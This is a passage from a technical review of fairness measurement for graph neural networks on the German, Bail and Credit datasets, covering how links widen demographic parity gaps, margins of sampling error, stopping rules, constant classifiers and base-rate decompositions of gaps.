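The GCN had a wider demographic parity gap than the MLP on every dataset, and a wider equal opportunity gap on German and Credit but not on Bail. The links did not usefully improve accuracy, and the GCN was 3 to 4 points less accurate than the MLP on Bail and Credit.

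The lack of benefit is unsurprising because the links only recorded how similar two rows' features were, and the MLP already had those features. Links that recorded friendships or payments between people could add new information.

Such links can still widen a gap if they mostly join people in the same group. Suppose a score has a normal distribution in each group, with a standard deviation of 1. One group's average is 0.25 above the approval cutoff and the other's is 0.25 below it. About 60% of the first group and 40% of the second pass, a gap of 20 percentage points.

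Now replace each person's score with the average of 16 people from the same group. The group averages stay where they were, but individual differences mostly cancel out, and the standard deviation falls to 0.25. About 84% of the first group and 16% of the second now pass, and the gap is 68 points. If only 12 of the 16 people come from the person's own group, the gap is 38 points. If eight do, it disappears. (This example treats the 16 people as a random draw from each group. People whom a graph links for their similarity differ less to begin with, so averaging would cancel less.)

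Qian and colleagues counted the links of each type, so we can check whether the real graphs have this property. The table compares the graphs' links with random pairs of people.

| | German | Bail | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links that join people with the same outcome | 59% | 78% | 74% |
| Random pairs with the same outcome | 58% | 53% | 66% |
| Links that join people in the same group | 80% | 52% | 96% |
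| Random pairs in the same group | 57% | 50% | 84% |

On German, the links contain almost no information about repayment but a lot about group membership. This fits the finding that the GCN was no more accurate than the MLP but had a gap five times as wide. *Disparity, Inequality, and Accuracy Tradeoffs in Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification* (Merchant and Castillo, 2023) describes the same mechanism, in which averaging over neighbours can strengthen the trace of group membership in a person's representation, particularly when people are mostly linked to others in their own group.

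The explanation is weaker for Bail, where the links show little tendency to join people of the same race in this count. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025) puts the share of same-race links somewhat higher, at 63%. Bail's links do tend to join people with the same outcome, so averaging may instead pull each group's predictions towards its recorded rate. The two groups' recorded rates differ by 7.5 points, very close to the GCN's gap of 7.4.

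Qian and colleagues also changed the links while keeping the people, features and outcomes the same. On German, they removed 4,000 links within the larger group between people with good loans and people with bad loans, and added 2,500 links between people who shared both a group and an outcome. The GCN's demographic parity gap fell from 36.7 to 24.5 points, and its equal opportunity gap fell from 28.8 to 6.2. Accuracy rose to 82%, but only because the researchers had used the recorded outcomes to choose the links, which a bank could not do for new applicants. The result is therefore better evidence about how links affect the gaps than about how they affect accuracy.

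About 29 points of the GCN's 37-point gap on German appeared only after researchers added links that the bank never recorded. A lender that trained an MLP on the original rows would have had no such links to average over. Papers on graph models often trace unfair predictions to biased data, which the network then inherits or amplifies, but for German that explanation overstates the role of the original table.

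This finding does not hold for Pokec-z, a graph in the same study taken from part of a Slovak social network, where the links are real friendships. The GCN was more accurate than the MLP there (69.4% against 65.2%), and its demographic parity gap was only slightly wider (4.8 points against 2.8). Real links can carry information that justifies using them, although they can still widen a gap.

### Later results for the same network

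Four more studies measured gaps for a plain GCN on at least two of the datasets. *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared ten fairness methods. *Model-Agnostic Fairness Regularization for GNNs with Incomplete Sensitive Information* (Tavassoli Kejani, Dornaika and Loubes, 2025) tested a fairness penalty that can be added to many networks. *Learning Fair Graph Representations via Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026 conference paper) introduced a method called FairSNR. Sasaki's study independently compared existing methods.

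The table gives the demographic parity gap for the plain GCN in each study.

| Study | German | Bail | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, 2021 | 41.9 | 8.5 | 10.8 |
| Qian and colleagues, 2024 | 36.7 | 7.4 | 11.5 |
| Dong and colleagues, 2024 | 32.4 | 8.5 | 20.6 |
| Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues, 2025 | 5.6 | 7.2 | 9.6 |
| Sasaki, 2025 | not tested | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| Liu and colleagues (FairSNR), 2026 | 33.8 | not tested | 12.5 |

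The Bail results are close to one another and to the 7.5-point gap of a perfect classifier. The German and Credit results differ from row to row, although every row is for nominally the same kind of network.

Differences in training probably explain some of this. Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues, whose German result was 5.6 points, trained on only 100 people and chose the final model with a score that rewarded small gaps. Their GCN was also worse at ranking borrowers, with an AUROC of 63% against 74% in the 2021 study. On Credit, Sasaki's GCN classified 78.2% of people correctly, which is hardly better than approving everyone, so we would expect a small gap.

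The graphs also differ in their number of links. Agarwal and colleagues report 1.4 million links for Credit, Sasaki about 305,000, and Dong and colleagues about 201,000. The smallest and largest Credit gaps in the table both come from the two sparser graphs, so the number of links alone cannot explain the disagreement.

Fairness methods did not reliably help in Sasaki's comparison. With a GCN and training stopped at the highest accuracy, four of the six methods that finished widened the demographic parity gap on Bail, and four widened it on Credit. The best result on Credit came from FairDrop, which removes links to weaken people's tendency to connect within their own group. It cut the gap from 3.8 to 1.4 points with almost no change in accuracy. This result fits the explanation based on links within groups, although the starting gap was small.

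### Which methods report the smallest gaps?

The smallest gaps in the 2025 and 2026 studies come from FairSNR and from the penalty of Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues, which they call EOSP. EOSP adds two terms to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = prediction loss + α × L_EO + β × L_SP

L_SP is the difference between the two groups' average predicted probability of the positive outcome. L_EO is the same difference among actual positives only. The penalty uses probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions because training needs a quantity that changes smoothly, and decisions jump at the cutoff. The weights α and β set how much each difference counts. Researchers can add these terms to a plain network or to an existing fairness method.

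FairSNR trains representations that are meant to keep only the information needed to predict the outcome. One part of the system predicts the sensitive attribute from the representations, and training adjusts them so that this prediction fails. Another part perturbs the representations and checks whether the predicted outcome changes.

The table includes the lowest demographic parity gap from each study's main results. For Bail, it also includes a second model, because the one with the lowest gap was much worse at ranking people. FairGB and DAB-GCN are earlier fairness methods.

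| Dataset and model | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | AUROC | Plain GCN's gap and AUROC in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, FairSNR | 0.6 | 0.4 | 66.2% | 33.8; 73.5% |
| German, GCN with EOSP | 2.0 | 1.9 | 63.2% | 5.6; 63.3% |
| Bail, DAB-GCN with EOSP | 4.3 | 4.7 | 79.9% | 7.2; 93.9% |
| Bail, FairGB with EOSP | 5.8 | 1.1 | 97.5% | 7.2; 93.9% |
| Credit, FairGB with EOSP | 0.9 | 1.1 | 74.7% | 9.6; 69.2% |
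| Credit, FairSNR | 1.7 | 0.7 | 68.3% | 12.5; 73.8% |

On German, small gaps came with weak predictions. FairSNR removed almost the whole gap, but its AUROC was 7 points lower than the plain GCN's, and its F1 score of 82.4% was the same as a model would get by approving everyone. In the same comparison, an older method called FairVGNN had a gap of 1.7 points and an AUROC of 72.1%, arguably a better tradeoff. The 2024 benchmark by Dong and colleagues had already reported an even smaller gap of 0.2 points for a method called EDITS, with an AUROC of 60.0%.

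EOSP did not always help on German either. When Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues added it to GraphSAGE, the demographic parity gap rose from 7.0 to 11.6 points. They also tried many combinations of α and β with a GCN. One brought the demographic parity gap to 0.00, but the equal opportunity gap was still 8.2 points.

On Bail, the model with the lowest gap, DAB-GCN with EOSP, was much weaker. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of actual positives and actual negatives it classified correctly, was 72.9%, against 94.5% for FairGB with EOSP. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50%. A score of 94.5% is remarkable for a model trained on 100 people to predict who will return to prison, and it adds to the suspicion that one of the inputs reveals the outcome.

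The Credit result is the most convincing. FairGB with EOSP had a gap of 0.9 points between age groups and a balanced accuracy of 69.9%, well above what approving everyone would score. A plain GraphSAGE network in the same study had a gap of 7.4 points and a balanced accuracy of 69.6%. The two models separated people who paid from people who defaulted about equally well, so most of the plain network's gap was not necessary for its accuracy.

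## How much of a measured gap is noise or a side effect of the evaluation?

On the German dataset, sampling error alone could produce a demographic parity gap of up to about 12 percentage points, because the usual test set has only 250 people. On Bail and Credit, which are larger, that margin is about 3 points. Gaps also depend on how researchers choose the final version of a model and on how many people that version refuses. Several of the smallest published gaps come from models that approve nearly everyone.

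### Sampling error

Suppose a finished classifier would approve a share p_A of all borrowers like those in group A, and the test set contains n_A of them. The number it approves varies from one test set to the next, like the number of heads in n_A tosses of a biased coin. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, use this binomial model for selection rates and error rates alike. The measured share has a variance of p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A. The two groups contain different people, so their variances add, and the standard error of the difference is

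SE = √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B )

In about 95% of test sets, the measured difference falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one.

Agarwal and colleagues do not state the size of their German test set, but their figures imply that it had 250 people. Every flip rate they report for German is a multiple of 0.08%, which is how much one changed prediction in one run would move the average over five runs of 250 people. About 78 of the 250 would come from the smaller group in the sex column. If the classifier approves 70% of each group, the standard error of the gap is √(0.21/78 + 0.21/172), or 6.3 points, and the 95% margin is 12.3 points.

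The table gives the same calculation for all three datasets, with a quarter of the people in the test set.

| | German | Bail | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the test set | 250 | 4,719 | 7,500 |
| People in the smaller group | 78 | 2,329 | 671 |
| Margin on the difference in selection rate | 12 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Margin on the difference in true positive rate | 13 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Margin on the difference in false positive rate | 24 | 2.4 | 7.5 |

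(The margins are in points. They assume selection rates of 70%, 38% and 80%, true positive rates of 80%, 80% and 85%, and false positive rates of 50%, 12% and 62%.)

Error rates are harder to measure because each is calculated from only some of the people. The false positive rate on the German dataset depends on about 75 defaulters, 27 of them in the smaller group, so an equalized odds gap of 20 points could be noise. The Credit dataset has the most people, but its margins of error are wider than Bail's on two of the three measures because few of its card holders are in the younger group.

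The GCN's gaps of 30 to 40 points on German and 7 to 9 points on Bail are far outside the margin, but the MLP's gap of 7.3 points on German is not. A test set of this size also can't separate a method with a gap of 0.6 points from one with a gap of 2. Even a perfect classifier would be hard to recognise, because its gap is 7.5 points on all 1,000 German loans but would usually fall between 0 and 18 on a random 250 of them.

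*Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues, 2026) also tests on a quarter of the people, while Sasaki tests on a fifth. *Certified Defense on the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) gives split rates of 0.4 for training and 0.55 for validation. If these are shares of the data, only 50 people in the German dataset remain for testing, and the margin is about 27 points. If 0.55 instead marks where the validation set ends, 450 people remain and the margin is about 9 points.

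The formula treats each prediction as independent. A graph network averages over linked people, so its predictions for them tend to be correlated, and the true margins for these models are probably wider.

### Why the spread over runs is a different quantity

Most papers print a standard deviation next to each gap, which readers can easily mistake for the margin of error from sampling the test set. Qian and colleagues, for example, averaged five runs with different random seeds to account for variation in the network's starting weights. If every run uses the same test people, an unusual test set affects all five runs in the same way. The variance of the average is then the sampling variance plus one fifth of the variance between runs, so adding seeds reduces only the second part.

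The sampling margin can be much wider than the variation between runs. When Agarwal and colleagues added NIFTY to a Jumping Knowledge network on Credit, the gap was 11.77 points, with a standard deviation of 0.09 across five runs. The sampling margin for a test set of 7,500 is more than 30 times that standard deviation.

Sasaki used a different random split for each of five runs, which is better because the people in the test set change too, so the spread across runs includes some sampling error. The spread is still not a proper margin of error, because the training sets overlap across splits, and so do the test sets.

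### Absolute values push small gaps upwards

Over many test sets, the signed difference between two groups averages out to the true difference, but its absolute value overstates the size of the gap on average because errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. If the true gap is zero, the reported gap averages √(2/π), or about 0.8, of the standard error, which is 5 points on German, 1.1 on Bail and 1.3 on Credit. If the true gap on German is 5 points, the reported gap averages 6.5. For a gap as large as the GCN's, the overstatement is negligible because sampling error almost never reverses the sign.

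Lum and colleagues proved that several common ways of summarising differences across groups overstate them for this reason. They also simulated 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups. Every measure they tried was too high on average, and more so when the groups were small.

They then trained a classifier on Adult, a table of 48,842 people from a US census database, to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The uncorrected 95% intervals suggested that the true positive rate varied between racial groups and between age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero.

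### Choosing when to stop training

Training passes through the data many times, and each pass, or epoch, produces a slightly different model. Researchers choose one of these models by comparing them on a validation set, which is separate from the training and test sets. Qian and colleagues found three rules for making this choice in code and experiments for fair graph networks, and applied all three to NIFTY with a GCN on the German dataset.

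| Version kept | Accuracy | F1 | Demographic parity gap | Approved, of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gaps, above a minimum accuracy and AUROC | 69.2% | 81.4% | 2.6 | 238 |
| Lowest validation loss | 69.2% | 80.3% | 8.2 | 216 |
| Highest validation AUROC | 61.6% | 68.6% | 5.6 | 131 |

The last column is not in the paper but follows from the other figures. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, equals 2TP / (2TP + E), where TP is the number of repayers the model approves and E is its total number of errors. An accuracy of 69.2% means 77 errors among 250 people, so an F1 of 81.4% implies that TP is 168. If 175 of the 250 repaid, in line with the whole dataset, the model refused 7 repayers and made its other 70 errors by approving defaulters, so it approved 238 people in total.

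The three rules therefore selected models that approved 95%, 86% and 52% of people. A lender would consider these very different policies, but all three would appear in a results table as "NIFTY".

The ranking of the rules also changes between comparisons. In a second comparison on German, in the paper's appendix, the gaps were 1.7, 1.1 and 6.9 points, and the lowest-loss rule went from the largest gap to the smallest. On the larger datasets, the same three rules gave gaps of 2.1 to 4.9 points on Bail and 8.8 to 13.3 points on Credit.

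Using different stopping rules for different methods can also distort comparisons within one paper. Qian and colleagues point out that the NIFTY paper kept the version with the lowest loss for NIFTY but the version with the highest AUROC for FairGNN. FairGNN trains a network so that a second model cannot recover the sensitive attribute from its representations. The NIFTY paper reported a gap of 38.1 points for FairGNN on German, while Qian and colleagues, who chose versions with small gaps, measured 1.8. Their other settings may have differed too, so the stopping rule might not explain the whole difference.

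Sasaki compared three stopping rules. One maximised accuracy, one maximised F1, and one maximised accuracy plus F1 minus half the sum of the gaps. Testing each rule with eight methods and four types of network gave 96 combinations, and the choice of rule substantially affected the results. With so many combinations, the smallest gap on any dataset will partly be due to luck.

### Approving everyone

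A classifier that approves everyone has no demographic parity or equalized odds gap. It gets 70% accuracy and an F1 of 82.4% on German, and 77.9% accuracy and an F1 of 87.6% on Credit. These scores are respectable compared with those of the published models.

The method for recovering approvals also works approximately on averages over several runs. The table shows its output for Qian and colleagues' results on the German dataset.

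| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Demographic parity gap | Implied share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 70.0% | 82.4% | 0 | 100% |
| FairGNN | 69.8% | 82.1% | 1.8 | 99% |
| MLP | 71.4% | 82.3% | 7.3 | 92% |
| NIFTY | 70.4% | 81.1% | 4.8 | 87% |
| GCN | 71.5% | 80.0% | 36.7 | 72% |

FairGNN appears to have refused only three or four people in 250, so its small gap is weak evidence that it learned to treat the groups alike.

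Some of the difference between the MLP's and the GCN's gaps on German may also come from how many people each model refuses. If a model refuses 8% of people, its gap can be at most about 26 points, which happens when everyone it refuses belongs to the smaller group. A model that refuses 28% can have a much larger gap. To isolate the effect of the links, researchers could set each model's cutoff so that both approve the same share of people.

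An F1 score close to the baseline suggests near-constant predictions but does not prove them. Agarwal and colleagues report that a plain GIN network on the German credit dataset had an F1 of 82.6% and a gap of 14.9 points. It cannot have approved everyone, because its gap would then have been zero.

#### Four constant runs on Credit

For the MLP on Credit, the published averages and standard deviations are enough to work out what happened in each run. Qian and colleagues report the following over five runs:

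| | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.91% | 1.94 |
| F1 | 86.32% | 2.48 |
| Demographic parity gap | 2.26 | 4.51 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 1.78 | 3.56 |

For both gaps, the standard deviation across the five runs is twice the average, apart from rounding. If the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by five, this is possible for five non-negative numbers only when four of them are zero. The fifth run must then have had a demographic parity gap of five times the average of 2.26, or 11.3 points.

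The other two rows fit the same pattern. If four runs had the same accuracy and the fifth was lower, the four must have scored 77.88% and the fifth 73.0%. The same reasoning gives an F1 of 87.56% for the four. A classifier that approves everyone gets exactly these scores, so the MLP almost certainly approved everyone in four of its five runs.

In the earlier comparison on Credit, the MLP's gap was 2.3 points and the GCN's was 11.5, but the only MLP run that refused anyone had a gap of 11.3 points. That run's accuracy was 73.0%, close to the GCN's average of 73.6%. These results give no reason to think that the links widened the gap.

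The likely cause is the stopping rule that Qian and colleagues designed to replace the other three. It selects the version with the smallest sum of gaps from those whose accuracy, F1 and AUROC reach 95% of the best validation scores, or as little as 90% if necessary. On Credit, a version that approves everyone easily passes the accuracy and F1 thresholds. AUROC does not rule it out either, because it measures how well the model ranks people, regardless of where the cutoff lies. The MLP's AUROC averaged 71.4% and barely changed between runs. A version that approves everyone has gaps of zero, so once it qualifies, no other version can have a smaller sum.

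#### Other constant models and random guesses

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues found that, on the German dataset, their own models and other fair methods tended to predict the most common outcome for everyone. They suggest that the artificial links may be the cause. In their FairGNN result, with age as the sensitive attribute, accuracy was 71.2%, F1 was 83.18% and the gap was zero. Approving everyone would produce all three figures if 71.2% of the people in the test set repaid.

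A model can also show no gap because it gives everyone a negative prediction. Qian and colleagues trained FairGNN to predict which of about 400 basketball players earned more than the median salary. The version with the highest validation AUROC predicted that none of them did, so it had an F1 of zero and no gap on either measure. Its test AUROC of 79.8% was still the highest in the comparison.

Bail is less vulnerable to this problem. Only 37.6% of its people have the positive label, so a model that predicts the positive outcome for everyone gets an F1 of 55%, and one that predicts the negative outcome for everyone gets zero. Most of the published models score between 68% and 82%, higher than either constant model.

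Random guesses also tend to produce small gaps, since they do not depend on group membership. Dong and colleagues report a gap of 0.35 points on German, with a standard deviation of 1.75 over three runs, for CrossWalk, a method that learns from random walks along the links. Its AUROC was 51.4%, close to chance. Absolute gaps cannot be negative, so three that average 0.35 can have a standard deviation of at most about 0.6. The researchers may have averaged signed gaps, which would let gaps in opposite directions cancel, or the 1.75 may describe something else.

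### Different splits and different versions of the data

A gap of zero on one split may not recur on another. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues estimated this variation by cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests on each in turn. They then ran a final test on separate people. A plain graph convolutional network (GCN) on the basketball data had a gap of 0.00 in the final test, but the spread across the five parts was 9 points.

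Small training sets also make the gaps less stable. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) describes text classifiers that predict occupations such as surgeon. Their gender gaps varied more when the training sample was smaller, and were particularly unstable with 10,000 or 20,000 examples. The German credit dataset is much smaller, with 1,000 people in total, and Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues trained on only 100 of them.

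Data preparation matters too. The German graph by Agarwal and colleagues has 27 features for each borrower. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues turned the same table into 63 features and linked each person to the 10 most similar others instead of using a similarity threshold.

The age groups also seem to differ from the usual ones. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues describe the older group as over 25, which would leave 19% of borrowers in the younger group, but in their statistics that group is only 14.9%. They probably counted 25-year-olds as older. The correlation they publish between age group and outcome implies a base-rate difference of about 13 points, compared with 15 under the usual division. The different cutoff would therefore make a perfect classifier's demographic parity gap about 2 points smaller. A test set of 250 would also contain only about 37 younger borrowers, which widens the margin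 of error to 16 points.

### What a sound report would include

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by publishing a few more numbers:

- the number of test people in each group with each outcome
- each group's selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate
- signed gaps, with a 95% interval for each
- a row for approving everyone, and one for refusing everyone
- results over many random splits, as well as over seeds
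- one rule for choosing the final version, fixed in advance and applied to every model
- the exact features, links and group cutoffs

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) recommends confidence intervals and builds fairness measures from hypothesis tests. These measures give developers a reason to collect more data on small groups, because more data narrows the interval.

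Researchers often compute the interval with the bootstrap, which draws new test sets at random from the people in the original one and recalculates the gap each time. Lum and colleagues showed that this resampling adds a second layer of noise, which further inflates measures of variation between groups. In simulations with 100 groups and no true differences, the uncorrected 95% intervals never contained the true value, while their corrected intervals did so more than 99% of the time. With only two groups, researchers can avoid this bias by bootstrapping the signed difference.

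To compare two methods, researchers should test both on the same people and calculate an interval for the difference between their signed gaps. People who get the same prediction from both models then add no noise to that difference. If the models disagree on 10% of the German test set, the margin of error on the difference is at most about 8.5 points, compared with 17 for two separate test sets.

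Even with better reporting, the German credit dataset would be too small for the comparisons researchers use it for. Testing on each of its 1,000 borrowers once, through cross-validation, would still leave a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Researchers would need about 9,400 test borrowers to reduce it to 2 points.

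## How much of a demographic parity gap comes from base rates?

Differences in base rates account for only a small part of the largest published gaps. With a graph convolutional network (GCN), they contribute about 2 of the 35 percentage points on the German dataset, 2 of the 13 on Credit and 5 of the 8 on Bail. The rest comes from unequal error rates. A classifier that applies one rule to everyone can still have unequal error rates, so the remainder does not measure discrimination.

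### Splitting the gap into three terms

The split starts from the selection-rate formula used for the lender, with b for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate:

selection rate = TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)

To compare two groups, subtract one group's formula from the other's. Each formula contains two products, and the difference between two products can be written exactly in terms of averages:

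x_A y_A − x_B y_B = (x_A − x_B) × average y + average x × (y_A − y_B)

Applying this rule to both products and collecting the base rates gives

gap = (b_A − b_B) × (average TPR − average FPR)
 + average b × (TPR_A − TPR_B)
 + (1 − average b) × (FPR_A − FPR_B)

The averages are unweighted means of the two groups' rates. The three lines are the base-rate term, the true-positive term and the false-positive term. The base-rate term cannot exceed the difference in base rates, and it equals that difference only for a perfect classifier (TPR of 1 and FPR of 0).

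The table applies the split to the lender described at the start, where 70% of group A and 50% of group B repaid. Figures are in percentage points, and negative terms favour B.

| | TPR 0.8 and FPR 0.2 in both groups | B's TPR falls to 0.7 and its FPR rises to 0.3 | Only B's FPR changes, to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | 12 | 12 | −3 |
| Base-rate term | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| True-positive term | 0 | 6 | 0 |
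| False-positive term | 0 | −4 | −12 |

In the first case, the whole 12-point gap comes from base rates. In the second, the gap is also 12 points, but unequal error rates contribute 2 of them. In the third, a large difference in how the lender treats defaulters outweighs the base-rate term, leaving a gap of only 3 points.

Economists use this kind of split to study wage gaps. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) describes the standard version, the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which divides a difference in averages into a part due to differences in the groups' characteristics and a part due to differences in how those characteristics relate to the outcome. Here the characteristic is whether a person repaid, and the outcome is the classifier's decision.

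These methods require choosing a reference. In the second case above, the base-rate term is 10 points using the average of the two groups' error rates, 12 using A's and 8 using B's. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) discusses how the choice of reference group can reverse a conclusion. The choice matters little when the base-rate term is small under every option, as it is on the German dataset.

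### Why demographic parity and equalized odds conflict

If equalized odds holds, the true-positive and false-positive terms are both zero. Garg and colleagues derived what remains:

gap = (TPR − FPR) × (b_A − b_B)

Under equalized odds, the demographic parity gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, the classifier approves repayers and defaulters equally often, so its decisions do not help predict who will repay. A useful classifier cannot satisfy both criteria when base rates differ. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) states the same conflict in terms of dependence, saying that the two criteria cannot both hold if the recorded outcome depends on the group and the prediction depends on the outcome.

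Le Quy and colleagues published results for a useless classifier of this kind, a logistic regression trained on the original table behind Credit. About 21% of the women and 24% of the men defaulted, but the model predicted that nobody would default, so the demographic parity and equalized odds gaps between women and men were both zero.

In January 2026, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, worked through the conflict with an invented bank that preselects mortgage applications. Of 6,000 experienced workers, 2,000 repaid on time, and of 2,000 young workers, 200 did. The base rates are therefore 33% and 10%. Three of their classifiers show the options:

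| | TPR, experienced and young | FPR, experienced and young | Selection rate, experienced and young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both criteria hold | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| Only equalized odds holds | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 43%, 34% |
| Only demographic parity holds | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% | 30%, 30% |

The classifier that meets both demographic parity and equalized odds predicts repayment no better than a lottery. The one that meets only demographic parity also has equal true positive rates, so a paper reporting just ΔSP and ΔEO would show zero for both. However, this classifier preselects about a quarter of the young workers who would not repay and only a tenth of the experienced ones.

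Bargh and colleagues also explain this geometrically. On a graph of TPR against FPR, all the points that give a group the same selection rate lie on a straight line with slope 1 − 1/b. The slope is −2 for the experienced workers and −9 for the young ones. If both groups have the same selection rate, their lines cross only where TPR, FPR and the selection rate are all equal, as they are in the lottery.

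They advise checking whether base rates differ before judging a classifier by its selection rates. When base rates differ, groups can have equal error rates despite different selection rates, or unequal error rates despite equal selection rates. Many investigators check only selection rates because they have no record of who would have repaid. The analysis assumes that the recorded outcomes are free of discrimination.

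The theorem concerns exact equality, but the conflict may be small in practice. On Credit, base rates differ by 5.6 points between the age groups. A classifier with equalized odds and a TPR 40 points above its FPR would have a demographic parity gap of 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error for the usual test set.

### The split on German, Bail and Credit

Most papers publish too little for an exact split, but base rates alone set a useful limit. The recorded outcomes on German differ by 7.5 points between the groups in the sex column. Unequal error rates must therefore account for at least 29 of the roughly 37 points that Qian and colleagues measured for a GCN. (By chance, the difference in base rates could be larger in a test set of 250 people, but an imperfect classifier passes on only part of it.)

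A closer estimate needs the average TPR and FPR, which follow approximately from a model's accuracy and F1 score. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Graph Neural Networks from Re-balancing*, report both for a GCN on all three graphs. Their figures imply a TPR of about 78% and an FPR of 46% on German, 77% and 13% on Bail, and 77% and 37% on Credit. With the base rates by group and the equal opportunity gaps, this is enough to estimate all three terms:

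| | German | Bail | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | 35.0 | 7.6 | 12.7 |
| Base-rate term | 2.4 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| True-positive term | 19.5 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| False-positive term | 13.1 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

On German, the false-positive term implies that approval rates for defaulters differed by about 40 points between the groups. Bail is the only dataset where base rates account for most of the gap. Base rates differ by 7.5 points on both datasets, but the GCN separates the two outcomes much better on Bail, so more of the base-rate difference shows up in its predictions.

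The published gaps are absolute values, so the table assumes that each model favours the group with the higher base rate and that the gaps in selection rate and TPR have the same sign. If the GCN on German favoured the other group, the base-rate term would narrow the gap, and unequal error rates would have to account for about 37 points instead of 33. A reversal on Credit would also increase the amount due to unequal error rates. A reversal on Bail is unlikely, since false positive rates, which average 13%, would have to differ by 17 points or more.

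Comparing a gap directly with the difference in base rates can therefore mislead. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) that Qian and colleagues trained on the German dataset had a gap of 7.3 points, almost the same as the 7.5-point difference in base rates. But its accuracy and F1 score imply that it approved about 95% of repayers and 84% of defaulters, so the base-rate term accounts for less than 1 point of the gap. Unequal error rates, or noise in a small test set, must explain the rest.

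An exact split is possible for one model on German. Le Quy and colleagues published separate error rates for each group from logistic regression, and these match whole numbers of people in a test set of 300:

| | "Women" | "Men" |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 58 of 59 | 128 of 150 |
| Defaulters approved | 21 of 29 | 47 of 62 |
| All approved | 79 of 88 (90%) | 175 of 212 (83%) |

The model approved a higher share of the "women", by about 7 points, although a smaller share of them repaid. (The survey reports 7.7, slightly more than its own error rates imply.) The true-positive term adds about 9 points, and the other two terms subtract about 2. Base rates cannot explain any of this gap, because they reduce it. But the margin of error is about 8 points, so another test set might show no gap.

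The same survey reports a much larger gap on COMPAS, a dataset of defendants in Broward County, Florida, that the news organisation ProPublica assembled. Logistic regression predicted reoffending more often for one racial group than for the other, by 34 points. Recorded reoffending rates differed by about 13 points, but the base-rate term accounts for only about 3 points of the gap.

### Why the remainder does not measure discrimination

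Applying one cutoff to groups with different risks usually produces unequal error rates as well as a demographic parity gap. The base-rate term therefore shouldn't be treated as the justified part of the gap, or the other two terms as the model's bias.

Barr and colleagues repeat an example in which 90% of professional thieves reoffend and 10% of amateurs do. Group 1 has 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, and group 2 has 10 professionals and 100 amateurs. Suppose a classifier labels every professional as high risk and every amateur as low risk, without considering the group. It labels 91% of group 1 and 9% of group 2 as high risk, a gap of 82 percentage points. The false positive rate is 53% in group 1 and 1% in group 2, and the true positive rates are 99% and 47%.

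The split assigns only 30 of the 82 points to base rates and 52 to unequal error rates. But the classifier treats all professionals alike and all amateurs alike, whatever their group. The groups differ only in their share of professionals, and this difference produces all three terms of the split. So although the split is arithmetically exact, it does not separate causes.

The base-rate term may also reflect discrimination. If police or lenders treated one group more harshly when the outcomes were recorded, that treatment may account for part of the difference in base rates.

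The split rules out lower recorded repayment as the only explanation for the 35-point gap on German, since equal error rates would have left a gap of about 2 points. Explaining why the error rates differ requires other evidence, such as how the model was trained or how risk is distributed within each group.

### Balancing the data in Wisconsin

If unequal base rates caused most unfairness, training a model on data with equal base rates should reduce it. *Data-Centric Factors in Algorithmic Fairness* (Li, Goel and Ash, 2022) tested this on about 1.5 million convictions in Wisconsin between 2000 and 2018. The models predicted whether a person would commit another crime within two years of the judgment, using sex, age, type of offence and number of earlier offences, but not race.

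In the full data, reoffending was recorded in 46.4% of cases involving Black defendants and 40.3% of those involving white defendants. The researchers published error rates for each group, so the gaps can be split almost exactly. XGBoost combines many decision trees. In every column, the model more often labels the group named first as high risk.

| | XGBoost, Black and white | Logistic regression, Black and white | XGBoost, Native American and Hispanic |
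|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | 4.7 | 2.8 | 18.9 |
| Base-rate term | 1.7 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| True-positive term | 1.4 | 0.4 | 7.9 |
| False-positive term | 1.7 | 1.1 | 6.6 |

(Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Base rates account for less than half of every gap. Li and colleagues also subtract the difference in base rates from the gap and call the result "bias amplification". For XGBoost and the first pair of groups, the result is about −1.4 points, which they would read as the model reducing the disparity, even though about 3 points of the 4.7-point gap come from unequal error rates. The subtraction compares the model with a perfect one, so a weak model will often appear to reduce bias.

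For the balancing experiment, the researchers set aside 20% of the cases for testing. From the rest, they made five kinds of training data by removing cases at random, and repeated each removal 30 times:

- fewer white than Black defendants, reversing the original imbalance
- equal numbers of Black and white defendants
- equal base rates, by removing Black defendants who reoffended
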